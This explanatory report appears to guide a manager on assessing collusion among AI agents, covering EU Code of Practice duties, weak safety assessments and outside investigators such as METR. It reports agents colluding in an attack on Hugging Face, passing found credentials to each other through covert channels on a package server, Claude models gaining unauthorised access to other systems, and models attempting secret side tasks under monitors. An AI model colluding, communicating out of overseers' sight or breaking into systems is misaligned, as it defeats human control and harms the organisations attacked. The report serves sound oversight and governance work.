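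System cards, which developers publish with new models, add little information about collusion. The favouritism test comes from the card for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra gives a lower rate of serious misconduct in simulated coding tasks, but that figure does not separate what agents did alone from what they did together.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting expected 5 to 15 such companies. The software company buys its models, so the chapter doesn't apply to it.

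The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists "colluding" with other AI systems among ten model propensities that developers should treat as possible sources of risk, but its glossary doesn't define the word. The four risks the chapter specifies are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Collusion isn't one of them. A developer therefore has to consider collusion as a possible cause of, say, a cyberattack, but has a lot of freedom in deciding how closely to examine it.

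The duties only partly cover models that a company keeps internal. Developers that sign the Code agree to write a safety framework covering the models they are developing or using, and to run lighter tests throughout a model's life. But the full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, and the EU's AI Office normally receives the report by then. A model that never goes on the market might never get a full assessment. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, which OpenAI told METR it had not intended for production.

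The duty to report serious incidents is broader because it covers a model's whole lifecycle. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must later analyse the root cause. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a company in its position would have had until July 25 to report it. The Commission could not yet have enforced the rule, since its powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

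*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy essay on METR's May report, argues that American lawmakers focus on testing public products before release and so miss the larger risks inside companies. This criticism applies less to the Code, but it does apply to the timing of the full assessment.

The software company can still borrow from the Code's list of reasons to update a report, which includes new tools, a change in how people use the model, a near miss involving a similar model, and new evidence that the original tests were unrealistic.

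### Four signs of a weak assessment

An assessor who multiplies two miss rates has assumed that the checks are independent. In the earlier company example, that assumption implied that the reviewer and the monitor would both miss two of the 200 planted changes. If both missed the same nine, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because independent checks would share nine or more misses in fewer than one in 4,000 such tests. The manager should ask how many changes both checks missed, which the company can count if it kept its test records. The same concern applies to Anthropic's use of one Claude model to grade a test of another Claude model acting as a monitor, although Anthropic disclosed this.

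Another weak assessment assumes that agents are isolated because they have no messaging tool. Agents without one may still be able to see each other's activity. OpenAI meant its agents to be fully isolated, but METR understands that the package server was not designed to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were downloading before any of them had posted a message. METR reports that, besides using the main board, agents communicated in at least three other ways through the server and at least two outside it. The manager should look for a test in which two agents tried to pass information by any route, and send the assessment back if it contains only a list of permissions.

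Testing agents one at a time can miss what a group would find. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of coming across an exposed password. In 300 runs with a single agent, the company would have only a 26% chance of seeing this happen at least once. But if 1,200 agents can talk to each other, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the password, and then all of them can use it. Something similar happened in July, when one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

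A safety argument based on limited capability may be correct when it is written, but it can quickly become outdated. Rein found that the models he tested were "comically bad" at key steps of a rogue deployment, according to 80,000 Hours, which recorded its discussion of the findings on May 15. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Those agents ran mostly on a different model, so Rein's finding may have been right about the models he tested, but it would have been a poor guide to what agents could do that summer.

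Anthropic made a capability argument for Opus 4.6, which succeeded at SHADE-Arena's secret side task only 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with similar abilities and a real hidden goal would very probably get caught. But if ten agents each made one independent attempt, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. The low success rate protects a company only if someone acts on the early failures, and OpenAI's staff saw three warnings without stopping the behaviour. The manager should accept a capability argument only for the models it covers, and only until the company replaces them.

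### The case for outside investigators

Even an honest company may fail to look in the right place when it investigates itself. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. METR's request had made the evidence more complete before METR judged any of it.

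After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that outside researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. One of METR's questions is whether different instances of a model colluded. The table compares the access METR wants, according to The Decoder, with the access it had at OpenAI.

| What METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
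| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreement |
| A judgement on the planned fixes | Outside the agreement |

OpenAI says it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so even its own researchers could not run it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not test whether the agents would behave the same way again.

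METR accepted seven questions, including whether the agents had collaborated and how. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and added the question of whether the hacking test itself had contributed. METR could publish the general scope and terms of the agreement, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The missing details about training matter most to an assessor of collusion, because training may explain why the agents were so willing to cooperate.

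Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what outsiders publish. Training details can help competitors, and transcripts of an attack can help other attackers or identify victims who have not come forward. Anthropic said it redacted the Mythos Preview report because of commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse.

An investigator with wide access may still not be free to publish all its evidence. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over their risk analysis. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence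 is missing but have to trust METR about what it contains.

People disagree about how far to trust METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that METR's staff are too close to the people they examine. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In its report on OpenAI, it also says that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. These are good reasons to want more than one outside investigator and a regulator that a company cannot dismiss, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

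The EU's Code partly addresses this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign it must use independent evaluators unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find an evaluator after a reasonable effort. Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially. The Code also provides for them to control the publication of their findings, which METR could not fully do at OpenAI.

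Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, has a different worry about relying on auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Researchers can develop one only if they can see and criticise the evidence. This applies strongly to collusion, which experts still define differently, so redacting evidence does more harm here than it would in an established field such as accounting.

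Outside testers also need to keep their tests secret. Running a private collusion test through a developer's systems normally reveals the test to the developer, who could then train its models to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double blind" method, by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and his co-authors, which aims to protect both the model and the test questions. They demonstrated it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. A collusion test would be harder to keep secret because it needs several agents, their tools and a long record of what they did.
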